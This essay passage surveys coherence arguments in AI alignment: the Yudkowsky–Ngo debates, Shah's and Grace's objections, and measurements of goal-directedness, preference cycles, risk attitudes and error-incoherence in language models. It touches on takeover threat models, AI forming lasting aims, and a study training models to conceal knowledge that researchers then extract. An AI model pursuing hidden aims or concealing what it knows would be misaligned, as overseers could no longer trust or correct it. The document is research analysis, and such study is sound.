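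Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor couldn't learn from those theorems what makes a liver healthy. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors doing triage should act as if each patient had health points. Ngo agreed that this could be useful for setting priorities, but he expected bad results from using the same concept to design an artificial liver. He thought understanding an AI's goals would similarly require an account of its concepts and desires and how they work together.

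Yudkowsky predicts that a network will come to weigh outcomes inside itself by both value and likelihood. Researchers have begun to examine simpler parts of the problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and found that it generally headed for the goal on grids of various sizes. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the grid but held up when they transformed the grid without changing its difficulty.

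They then trained probes, small models used to detect information in a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before it moved, its internal activity shifted from representing the layout of the grid towards representing the next action. These results are evidence that the model had the information it needed to pursue the goal. However, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and representing a goal's position isn't the same as having a utility function.

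### Measuring how fully a model pursues a goal

Researchers can also measure goal-directedness without settling what goals are. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Shah is one of the co-authors. Their formula compares the model's average result, R, with two others:

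GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result the model's abilities would allow. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1.

All the tasks involve three, four or five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If the model can measure blocks well enough for its towers to average 17.2 cm, but they average only 16.4 cm, its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17.2 − 15) = 1.4/2.2, or about 0.64.

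| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers as well, despite random errors and distractions |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

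Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement was typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 cm. The models could take as many measurements as they liked. In the tasks that involved building two towers, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

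To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the first task, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but always built the tower that was tallest by its estimates. For the harder tasks, they also separately tested how well a model could think of arrangements, evaluate them, choose the best and build it.

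They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measurement, though this could have been due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Its towers were worse than they could have been. Conversation length doesn't fully explain such results, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers guided them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

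More able models weren't consistently more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also measured how persistently each model rebuilt a fallen tower, and the order was similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This suggests the score measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least across block-building tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

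These results don't establish how goal-directedness changes with capability. All eight models are now well behind the best systems, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's responses. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and that they know how to combine the small tasks. The researchers found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although all needed a hint that their first arrangement of two towers might not be the best.

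The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either aim could conflict with measuring a block many times. If the model balanced these aims consistently, its choices could fit a single utility function perfectly while its score stayed well below 1.

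## Whether capability pushes a system towards coherence, and how far

Shah's twitching robot shows that a coherent system need not pursue goals, but not which systems are likely to appear. Grace objects that his argument is only about what coherence logically implies. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without ruling out any other. She also thinks a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a utility function that fits its behaviour isn't enough to show that it is coherent.

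Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 a week for an upgrade that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the classes, although the ordinary membership cost $5. The program may prefer having a membership, having a better one and keeping money, but weigh these differently in each comparison. If so, it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards, which is a reason for it to change. An observer could also suppose that it likes this exact sequence of purchases.

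It is hard to say what counts as a preference inside a single system, so Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to its own correction. The agent may repair its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may repair them, or more coherent rivals may beat it. She works out only self-repair and expects the other two to be similar. They may differ more than she allows, because each corrects only the losses that someone notices or some process detects.

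### Self-repair

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to correct its own incoherent preferences. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if it involves many preferences that the agent can't inspect directly. The realistic chance of a loss has to be large enough to take priority over other problems. The agent also has to see the loss as a reason to change its preferences, since it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was good. Finally, it must be able to change them. Grace concludes that agents are pushed towards coherence, but possibly "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

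Grace also guesses how an agent's preferences change when it repairs an inconsistency. Suppose an agent will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. It can lose five blue balls by buying a red one at fifteen and selling it at ten. Grace expects such an agent to end up valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones, rather than developing a taste for a particular sequence of trades or for something unrelated. The repaired agent wants much the same things as before but pursues them more effectively because it wastes less. If this is typical, repair makes agents more goal-directed and rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

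An incoherent agent may still have reasons not to correct its preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales gives an example in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which Harris summarises. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop or reverse one of its own. If it reverses the last, the successor will prefer A to C. This protects the successor from one kind of loss, but the successor will now pay to swap C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

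Human beings are evidence that self-repair can be slow. As Grace notes, people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and that the strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on how hard repair is. An AI that can retrain itself might find it much easier than a person does. Humans may also have been under pressure towards incoherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

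### Training

Training can remove waste from a system even if the system doesn't detect it. In his first 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined a system that trades five apples for some item on Monday, trades that item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If it repeats this with all its apples, it has about a third of them left after five rounds. Training that rewards having apples will make such trades less likely. Yudkowsky argued that many small corrections of this kind add up to coherence across the whole system, much as the photons in a laser line up although no mechanism enforces this at every point.

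Whether corrections to individual trades add up to coherence depends on how the system stores its values. With 500 goods, there are 124,750 pairs that each need an exchange rate. If the system derives every rate from one list of prices in apples, 499 prices are enough, and no loop of trades can leave it worse off. But if it has learned each rate separately, as a habit, removing one losing loop may leave the others in place. Training then has to cover a great many combinations of goods to correct them all.

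Yudkowsky said in his second conversation with Ngo that the human brain is large "but the coherence in it is simple", and that simple patterns generalise widely. Ngo thought that humans act as consequentialists in new environments only because they can reflect on their own aims, or because the new environment is similar to the one they evolved in. If Ngo is right, coherence that a network learns on some tasks may not extend to very different tasks until the network can examine its own aims.

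Training also responds only to losses that affect the score. If the system buys the mysterious item in one training episode and sells it in another, neither episode contains the whole loop. Longer episodes contain more of these loops, so the pressure from training may depend more on the length and variety of the tasks than on the size of the network.

Makers may also correct preferences that are already coherent. An AI that values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is consistent, because a ball on Tuesday can count as a different good. But an owner who has just refused to pay $13 for the ball will be annoyed when the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. As AI Impacts notes, the owner may simply want the AI's preferences to match their own. The AI will then be coherent only to the extent that the owner is, and an owner with inconsistent wishes could train it to be inconsistent.

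### Exploitation and competition

Bales examines the claim that AI will avoid exploitation by money pumps. His first piece of evidence against it comes from companies, which face strong competition but often let their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members who rank three plans as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
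| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. This happens when two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Something similar can happen in a democracy when successive governments have different preferences.

This is weak evidence about AI, because competition removes a weakness only if some rivals don't have it, and a company's rivals usually have boards too. But it shows that an organisation can survive in a competitive market while being vulnerable to money pumps.

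Bales also thinks the benefits of immunity to money pumps are smaller than they look. To exploit an AI with a money pump, someone must know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have access to the right goods. Guarding against trades that nobody will offer is a waste of effort. An immune AI can still lose money to someone who lies to it or who understands the stock market better, so it might do better to study finance than to make its preferences more coherent. He concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh its benefits. But he accepts that optimisation will push AI towards avoiding exploitation in situations it meets often, especially where others are likely to take advantage of it.

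Even complete immunity to guaranteed losses wouldn't ensure that an AI maximises expected utility, because it might violate continuity. Suppose an AI won't accept any chance of killing someone, however small, in return for profit. It would give up a penny to avoid even a one in a billion chance of a death. That may be odd, but each penny buys a little safety, so the AI never suffers a guaranteed loss.

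Competition could still put pressure on such an AI, because a rival that accepts small risks may earn more. So competition and exploitation don't always push in the same direction. Grace suggests that competition acts even on systems without real preferences, by favouring those that place a consistent value on the resources they need to survive. That would produce coherence about money, energy or computing power, but not necessarily about anything else.

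### The cost of checking

Even an agent that wants to be coherent may not be able to afford it. The obvious way to look for cycles is to take outcomes three at a time. For n outcomes, the numbers of pairs and triples are

pairs = n(n − 1)/2 and triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs and 20,708,500 triples. With 5,000 outcomes, there are about 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion triples. Ten times as many outcomes therefore means about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triples.

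An agent that has already compared every pair of outcomes can check whether its preferences are transitive without looking at any triples. For each outcome, it counts how many others it finds no better. Its preferences are transitive exactly when it always prefers the outcome with the higher count and is indifferent between outcomes with equal counts. The check requires going through the pairs twice, which is less work than one would expect from the number of triples.

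The greater difficulty is the number of outcomes. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, it can turn out in about a billion ways, which makes nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs of outcomes. An agent that examined a billion pairs a second would take about 18 years to examine them all. This covers only transitivity among outcomes that are certain. Independence also constrains preferences between lotteries, of which there are infinitely many.

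An agent can avoid checking its preferences for cycles by using a formula that gives each outcome a number, since ranking outcomes by number can't produce a cycle. It still has to find the action with the highest expected value, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. Harris cites van Rooij and colleagues for the claim that avoiding exploitation in a sufficiently general way is computationally intractable, meaning the time required soon becomes impractical as the problem grows. Bales replies that an agent can make the problem manageable by describing the world more coarsely or by settling for an approximation. Both methods give up some accuracy to save time.

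So a sensible agent with limited resources will leave some inconsistencies alone. Repairing one is worthwhile if

N × q × L > C,

where N is the number of decisions the agent expects to make, q is the chance that the inconsistency affects any one of them, L is the loss when it does, and C is the cost of finding and repairing it. Suppose an inconsistency costs $2 in one decision out of every 10,000, and repairing it costs $500. Over a million decisions the agent would lose $200, so it should leave the inconsistency in place. Over ten million it would lose $2,000, so it should repair it. Like Arbital, Shah allows for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

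Greater capability can change this calculation, because faster computation lowers C and wider use of the system raises N. As long as the agent's options stay the same, the losses from its remaining inconsistencies should therefore keep shrinking. This is the best reason to expect coherence to approach a limit as capability grows.

### New things to be inconsistent about

A more capable agent usually knows about more outcomes. Suppose an agent has a true ranking but gets each pair the wrong way round with probability e, independently of the others. Three outcomes then form a cycle if the agent gets only the best and worst of them the wrong way round, or if it gets that pair right and both of the others wrong. The total probability is

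e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

| Outcomes | Error rate per pair | Triples that form a cycle | Number of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.99% | About 205,000 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.99% | About 206 million |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.0999% | About 21 million |

The agent in the last row makes a tenth as many errors per pair as the one in the first row, but considers ten times as many outcomes. A randomly chosen triple is about a tenth as likely to form a cycle, yet there are about a hundred times as many cycles. Similarly, with more tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads tends to fall further from half the number of tosses, even as the fraction of heads approaches one half.

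If the agent meets its options at random, the share of cycles matters, and the better agent loses less often. But a swindler who can search for a cycle has far more cycles to choose from with the better agent. The danger is probably smaller than the model implies, because real errors are more likely between outcomes of nearly equal value, where the agent loses little from a cycle.

Some evidence suggests that more complex minds are less consistent. Harris cites Keith Stanovich's finding that animals tend to choose more consistently than humans, and David Thorstad's argument that there may be a trade-off between processing complex information and avoiding exploitation. But animals may be more consistent simply because they distinguish fewer options, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent becomes less consistent about the options it could already distinguish as it gets more intelligent.

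*Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* goes further and claims that a superintelligence must have incoherent preferences. It starts from a definition by Google DeepMind researchers, who call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. A superintelligence that makes discoveries has to be open-ended, so it must sometimes pursue a search without knowing what it will find. The essay's example is a scientist who looks for alien life, which could lead to an invasion, peaceful contact, or just a Nobel Prize. If the scientist has no basis for assigning these outcomes probabilities, the search has no fixed place in the scientist's preference ranking. Yet the scientist isn't following a dominated strategy, and knowing something nobody else knows may even protect against exploitation.

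But a preference for the search can be coherent even if its result is uncertain, just as a preference for a lottery ticket can. If the scientist enjoys searching, a utility function can reward the search itself. If there are no grounds for any probabilities, the scientist's preferences may be incomplete, like those of the person choosing between the egg and the album, but not contradictory. The essay's formal model doesn't settle the matter either. One reader pointed out that it uses the same letter for two functions and treats a network's weights as depending on one another, although they are fixed numbers once training ends.

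The example does raise a problem for the idea of a limit, because an agent can't rank an outcome before thinking of it. An agent that ranks every outcome it already knows about may have to extend its ranking after a new discovery, and the axioms allow many ways to do that. The ranking could therefore become more consistent over familiar outcomes without ever being finished.

### The period before the limit

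Even if coherence grows with capability, AI may become dangerous long before it nears the limit. Ngo's doubts about consequentialism concerned this earlier period. He thought the messiness of the real world predictably makes such an abstraction less applicable.

Yudkowsky replied that you can infer very little from messiness unless you can say how it will change the outcome. He gave the example of a company that worries about how to serve a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers. Its theory about serving them may have been correct, but something else determined the outcome. Ngo answered that anyone who uses the theory to predict the future is also assuming that nothing else will determine the outcome, and that the prediction is false if this assumption is. Yudkowsky accepted this, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions openly.

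Soares, who moderated the discussion, thought much of the disagreement was about whether there would be a "half-capable" period between AI that mostly memorises shallow patterns and AI that pursues its aims with intense focus. Ngo's hopes depended largely on that period, because people could use it to learn how to align AI in practice, and systems without that focus might be enough to make the world safe.

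Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through this half-capable period quickly, though he said no single principle ruled out a long one. As a test of powerful AI, he suggested making two strawberries that are identical at the level of cells, though not molecules. He thought the first system able to do this would be focused enough to end the world. In a later note, he wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using systems that could dramatically increase the world's economic output.

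A long period in which AI systems are only partly coherent would give people time to study them. Those systems could still be dangerous, because an AI with conflicting aims can do great harm if it is good at pursuing each of them. The prediction of coherence would be less useful for working out what such an AI will do.

### Coherence on tasks that matter

Human behaviour gives another reason to doubt that capability and coherence grow together. One critic pointed out that people who want influence earn money, befriend powerful people and study subjects relevant to their work. People who want to resolve their inner conflicts go on long walks, try new ways of living or take psychedelic drugs, and some spend their whole lives at it and accomplish little else. Because gaining influence mainly requires knowledge of the world and becoming consistent requires self-knowledge, an agent with limited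 time has to choose which to pursue.

The usual reply is that the relevant kind of coherence is avoiding actions that get an agent less of everything it wants, which doesn't require freedom from inner conflict. A company's founder may have many private doubts and still not reverse its strategy every week. On this view, the need for coherence comes from tasks. If a project takes thousands of actions over several months, those actions have to work together, and a system that keeps undoing its own work won't finish. Developers want AI that can complete long projects, so they will select for this kind of coherence whether or not they think about utility functions.

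This is a good reason to expect coherence *within* a task, and it gets stronger as tasks get longer, but it is a weaker reason to expect coherence *between* tasks. One model can run as thousands of copies, each working for a different person, and those people's aims may conflict. Each copy might pursue its own task consistently even if no informative utility function fits all their choices. The worry that a trained model will have a lasting aim of its own depends on coherence between tasks.

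Some defenders of the argument think the first kind will lead to the second. They argue that impulses concerned with the distant future are the most likely to shape what a mind becomes, so these impulses should gradually bring the others under control. The critic answered that training data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its own plans do. Training might also strengthen short-term impulses if it rewards them. The defenders' argument seems most plausible for a single AI that runs for a long time and can change itself, and least plausible for copies that start afresh with each task.

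### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could distinguish a general move towards coherence from the repair of particular losses by looking at which inconsistencies disappear.

| What to examine | If coherence is becoming general | If systems repair only costly losses |
|---|---|---|
| Trades between goods that never appeared together in training | Losing loops disappear here too | Losing loops remain |
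| Inconsistencies that never cost anything | They become rarer along with the costly ones | They remain |
| Copies of one model on different tasks | They make the same trade-offs | Their trade-offs depend on the task |
| Outcomes that only a more capable model knows about | The model ranks them consistently from the start | It ranks them consistently only after losses |

To find out what pushes a system towards coherence, researchers would have to vary one possible cause at a time. They could give one network more training on tasks where waste lowers the score, give a second more computing power without that training, let a third inspect and change its own preferences, and expose a fourth to traders who try to exploit it. If only the first became more coherent, coherence would depend on that kind of training rather than on capability in general.

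Researchers need to define consistency before they run such tests, because different kinds may not improve together. For example, one researcher trains models to deny knowing something, such as the results of the 2024 US elections, and then tries to get the information out of them. The researcher expects this to remain fairly easy as models get smarter, even though it would be much harder with a model that kept secrets consistently. A model could therefore get better at long projects and at avoiding bad trades while remaining poor at hiding what it knows.

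## Measured coherence in language models

Since 2025, researchers have measured the consistency of language models in several ways, and the measures don't all improve together. Three studies measure preference coherence, which is how well a model's stated choices between options fit a single utility function. A fourth uses problems with known answers to measure error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. A model could rank every outcome consistently and still make a different mistake each time it tries to fix the same bug.

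### Choices between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, swapping the order of the options, to estimate the probability that the model picks one over the other.

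They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers vary, this utility is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 1, the language model should pick the better one 76 per cent of the time. With variances of 1/4, it should do so 92 per cent of the time.

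A model's choices can fail to fit this formula, whereas Shah's construction gives a utility function even to a twitching robot. The formula has two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, or 1,000 in all, to fit choices between 124,750 pairs. It also can't reproduce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, because it predicts that x beats y more than half the time only if x has the higher mean. Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula fits larger models better.

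They also looked for cycles directly by sampling sets of three outcomes. A model that answered each pair at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets. The rate fell as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was below 1 per cent for the largest models. The example agent in the previous section, which gets one pair in a hundred the wrong way round, has about the same rate.

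The absence of preference cycles shows only that a model can rank the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries and reported that larger models come closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They treat a model's preferences as more complete if its answers are more decisive and change less when the question changes form, and larger models score higher on both measures. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap, so it may have one even when it answers decisively.

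The decline in cycles is relevant to whether coherence spreads beyond the tasks where incoherence hurts performance. Ordinary training seems unlikely to penalise a model for inconsistent choices between parrots and property rights, yet these inconsistencies became rarer too. Arbital's argument explains this only if coherence learned on some tasks generalises to others. A simpler explanation is that human writing contains a rough shared sense of how good or bad different events are, and a larger model may have learned it more accurately. A model that answers from one such scale will rarely produce cycles, whether or not it would act to bring about the events it ranks higher.

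### Improving one of the options

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle in *Incoherent Values?* to challenge the claim that models have coherent values. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. Their instructions suggest, for example, varying a generator's quality from poor to excellent. After people reviewed the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked the order of their steps, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

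Each step of a ladder was compared 20 times with each of 30 other outcomes. Each pairing of a ladder with an outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed.

The models failed even though they understood the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. So a model may prefer step 5 to step 4, but choose step 5 less often than step 4 when each is compared with the same third outcome.

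| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they haven't tested this. Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table and made GLM-4.5 worse. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano did better than the full GPT-5.4 did without it.

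The test is very strict. A model fails the whole curve if it chooses one step in 10 of 20 trials and the next step in 9. The curve could fall at any of six places, so if each had an independent 92 per cent chance of no fall, only about 60 per cent of curves would pass. Most curves go up overall, and for about 95 per cent of ladders the position of a step helps to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues held back from their analysis. The low pass rates are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles, because a model can have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes and still be unreliable about small improvements.

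The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves had a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model, so at least 22 per cent must have passed without one. The lack of a trend isn't necessarily incoherent, since a war may outweigh any improvement to a generator. But in all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate while reducing the share of curves with a reliable trend. Some of the gain in pass rate may come from firmer answers that respond less to the improvements.

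A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained had the lowest pass rate, 10.1 per cent. The finished model's rate was 79.5 per cent, which suggests that later training matters a great deal. However, Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained version from the probabilities it gave to each answer, which can show tiny dips that 20 repeated answers would hide, so the real gap may be smaller.

Models were also much less consistent on some subjects than on others. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about freedom in the training text. There were only four ladders on one subject and three on the other, too few to be confident about the reason.

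*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies to support the view that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training. The ladders are better evidence for the effect of training than for the effect of scale.

### Choices between gambles

A model's attitude to risk offers another way to measure consistency. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning 20 imaginary tokens, and otherwise nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the safe option. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model takes it over a sure 9. If the model accepts a sure 10, its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

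Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-sized models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also gave more stable answers, both when the researchers repeated a question and when they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. There were a few exceptions among the smaller models, which the researchers couldn't explain.

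They conjecture that newer models are more stable because these models calculate the expected number of tokens, which does not depend on the question's wording. In support of this, earlier models were closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning, and when they saw all the sure amounts together, which makes the comparison easier.

In realistic stories, the stability of a model's answers depended on the situation as well as on the model. In stories where a bad result only meant less revenue or fewer trips, risk-averse models changed their answers considerably when the wording changed. In stories where it meant that a bridge would close or the authorities would seize a bank, the models were just as risk-averse, but their answers hardly changed. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that a model is stable when a situation suggests one clear rule, such as maximising the expected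 amount or never crossing a threshold.

Recent models from other companies don't all fit the trend. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were almost perfectly stable, like GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw the sure amounts together or separately. (These figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability, although the paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model.) The later Opus 5.5 was so averse to risk that it often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't inevitably produce risk neutrality.

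A coherent agent can be risk-averse about money, because coherence means maximizing expected utility rather than expected dollars. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10 but not at $10 million, where it would accept about $9.2 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for the same gamble. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, both weaker models, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. Each of the four patterns fits some utility function for money, so the differences don't show that one model is more coherent than another. An unexplained change of answer when the options are reordered is better evidence of incoherence.

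The experiments don't test the axiom of independence either. The contradiction in Allais's puzzle appears only when the probabilities change, and every gamble in the experiments had a 50 per cent chance of each result.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by acting inconsistently. They divide a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Then

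error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The measure approaches 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction. It is a share of the error, so it can rise while the model improves, as in this example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
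| Stronger model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The stronger model has a quarter of the weaker model's error, yet its error-incoherence is twice as high. Error-incoherence rises whenever squared bias shrinks by a larger factor than variance. Here squared bias falls by a factor of six and variance by a factor of two.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included MMLU, the harder science questions of GPQA, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and the repaired code must pass a set of tests.

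If a model's code passes a SWE-bench test in a fraction p of its attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. For a set of tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test picked at random from the model's failures, so when it is high, trying again often helps.

#### Longer reasoning and more actions

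The clearest result is that models' errors were more inconsistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions, which held across nearly all the tasks. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer. But Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

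This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is less sure of the answer. When models were deliberately given a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself were the cause.

Averaging several attempts also helped o4-mini on GPQA. Its variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and its bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

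#### Larger models

How error-incoherence changes with model size depends on the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 didn't show the rise on hard MMLU questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

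The same pattern could arise from accuracy alone. On hard questions, a larger model may sometimes find answers that a smaller one never finds, which turns bias into variance. On easy questions, it may always be right where the smaller one was usually right, leaving only errors it makes every time. Some of those could even be mistakes in the answer key, since the calculation assumes the key is perfect. The result reflects which errors remain and doesn't show that larger models act less consistently.

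#### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The algorithm moves downhill in steps of a fixed length, and the networks learned to write out each step in digits. The researchers ran each network from 4,096 starting points, for 2,048 steps each. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but squared bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

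This experiment is the most direct test of whether a system becomes a good optimiser before it has the right goal, but its variance is different from that in the other experiments. The networks always wrote the most likely digit, so a second run from the same starting point would follow the same path. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points rather than repeated attempts at one task.

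A network that imitated the algorithm perfectly might also score high on error-incoherence. An algorithm with a fixed step length can't settle exactly at the lowest point, so it keeps stepping back and forth across it. If its final positions are scattered evenly around that point, their average is correct and nearly all of the tiny remaining error is variance. Variance's share of the error could then approach 100 per cent because the networks had learned to copy the algorithm well.

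### Whether the Hot Mess paper overstates its case

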